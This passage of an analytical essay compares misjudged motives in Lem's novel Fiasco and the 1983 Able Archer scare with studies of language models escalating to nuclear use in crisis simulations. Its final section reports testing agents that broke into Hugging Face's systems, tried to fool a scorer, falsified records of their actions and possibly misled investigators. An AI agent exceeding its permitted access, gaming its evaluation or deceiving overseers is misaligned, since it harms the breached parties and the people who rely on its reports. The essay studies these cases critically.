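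Able Archer is a useful comparison for *Fiasco* because it really happened, so a newly released document can prove a historian wrong about what Soviet leaders feared. Critics' theories about the Quintans cannot be tested this way. The case also shows that people can badly misjudge human opponents. American officials had embassies, interpreters, spies and nearly forty years of experience, and they still could not agree on whether the Soviets were scared. The crew's failure to understand what the Quintans wanted is therefore weak evidence that the Quintans were beyond understanding.

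Hindsight can make such a case look more or less dangerous than it was. The danger may look smaller because no war followed, but once historians have named the episode, routine alerts can start to look like steps towards catastrophe. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that the record suffers from survivorship bias, since every great-power crisis available for study ended without nuclear use. A single dramatic case also can't show how often governments make this mistake.

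### Language models as governments

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis as often as they like, whereas historians can't rerun 1983 with a less realistic exercise to see whether the Soviets stay calm. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each directed nations through a fourteen-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models chose from 27 options, from negotiation to war. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers could not predict when escalation would come. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare, though they appeared with most of the models. It adds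 that a 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results.

Three studies from 2026 add detail. Payne had models lead rival nuclear powers through long crises. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game in which each player could only attack or do nothing. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave models many written scenarios and asked for a single recommendation in each.

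| Study | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Chupilkin | 4 models, 320 games | War in 65% of ordinary games and 42.5% when players could send messages |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers on four nuclear topics | A nuclear threat or strike in 8–23% of answers about escalation, depending on the model, and a strike in under 2% |

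The 95 per cent and 2 per cent figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and had two players, so each contained about 31 choices. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the models or the games. Payne's games always ended with a winner, and some prompts told a leader that the opportunity might not come again.

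Payne's results partly support both of Jervis's models. The players made 268 nuclear moves, ranging from signals to strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them, which fits the spiral model. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Payne thinks its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond, as the deterrence model predicts. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won six games out of eight. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so the games don't show what a concession would have achieved.

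One of GPT-5.2's errors was much like the captain's in *Fiasco*, where the crew left fear off their list of possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 often acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2's written assessment gave two possible reasons, that Claude didn't foresee how others would interpret its moves or that it couldn't control its own escalation. The assessment omitted the possibility that Claude was doing this deliberately, and GPT-5.2 lost decisively.

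The simulation also replaced some moves at random with harsher ones. Only the player who had made the move was told, so the opponent could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate attack. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament, two began when an accident made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme.

Chupilkin describes his game as a security dilemma, but in a true security dilemma both sides prefer peace and fight because neither can be sure the other does. He told his players that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, and that mutual peace came second, so they had a motive to attack even if they understood each other perfectly.

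The players also had very little to misread, since 51 of the 52 wars in the ordinary games began in the first period, before either player had done anything. Allowing messages reduced the number of wars. Chupilkin credits the messages with building trust, but by his description a player could read the other's messages only from the next period on. Nearly all the wars in the games with messages also began in the first period, so most of the reduction must have come before anybody had read a message. The prospect of talking seems to have been enough to make some models hold back. Telling the players that the game would last exactly ten periods made war more common, and all eighty of those games ended in war.

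In their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the possible answers in a different order. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

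The name of the state affected the models' choices more than extra sentences in the prompt about its survival and a possible nuclear strike. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect what their training data said about each state's policies, or the state's reputation, and Jensen and colleagues reasonably decline to call it a bias. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier study in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States, so the pattern depends on which models researchers test and what they ask.

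*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of history between two fictional nations and varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The opponent behaved identically in both versions, so the difference is evidence about the models, not about how to read an opponent.

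These studies are much better evidence about models than about governments. The models faced no real consequences and were presumably trained on a good deal of Cold War strategy. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts, so they can't say whether 23 per cent is unusually high. The results still matter to governments that consult such systems, even if people make the final decision, as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form.

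### Motives in writing

Neither the Quintans nor the Soviet leaders wrote down their reasoning for the other side to read. Language models can produce theirs before each move, and Payne collected about 780,000 words of it. He says that describing the models as assessing their opponents is direct observation and not anthropomorphism, but he directly observed only text. Chupilkin is more careful and treats his players' reasoning as text generated under instructions, which records the considerations they wrote down but doesn't give direct access to a mind.

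In a real incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded from about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test scored them. An outsider might well have guessed instead that they wanted to steal the answers to their test.

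The agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they put enormous effort into finding out how to fool the scorer. But METR understands that OpenAI never set up this check and that the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

There are some reasons to trust METR's account of the agents' motive. The investigators could compare the agents' reasoning with their actions and with more than 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another. A cover story would have had to stay consistent across hundreds of agents. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed no apparent interest in falsifying their reasoning.

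But the investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The model that did the reading was also one of the two known to have taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified actions, though the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. The messages were hard to follow without a lot of context, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

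A stronger test would be to change what the agents believed and see whether their behaviour changed. If researchers convinced the agents that nobody would check how they had found their answers, those that only wanted to satisfy a scorer should stop trying to break in, while those that wanted something else from Hugging Face should continue. METR couldn't try this with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

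Written reasoning makes such agents easier to understand than the Quintans, even when it isn't fully reliable, because it can suggest a motive that an observer would not have thought of. Few people would guess that the motive for a break-in was a wish to understand the marking scheme. Once the agents' words had suggested it, investigators could look for evidence for and against it. The crew of the Hermes had to think of every motive themselves. A Quintan logbook might have led them to consider fear, but they would have had to decipher it first, whereas the agents wrote mostly in a clipped English they had learned from people.
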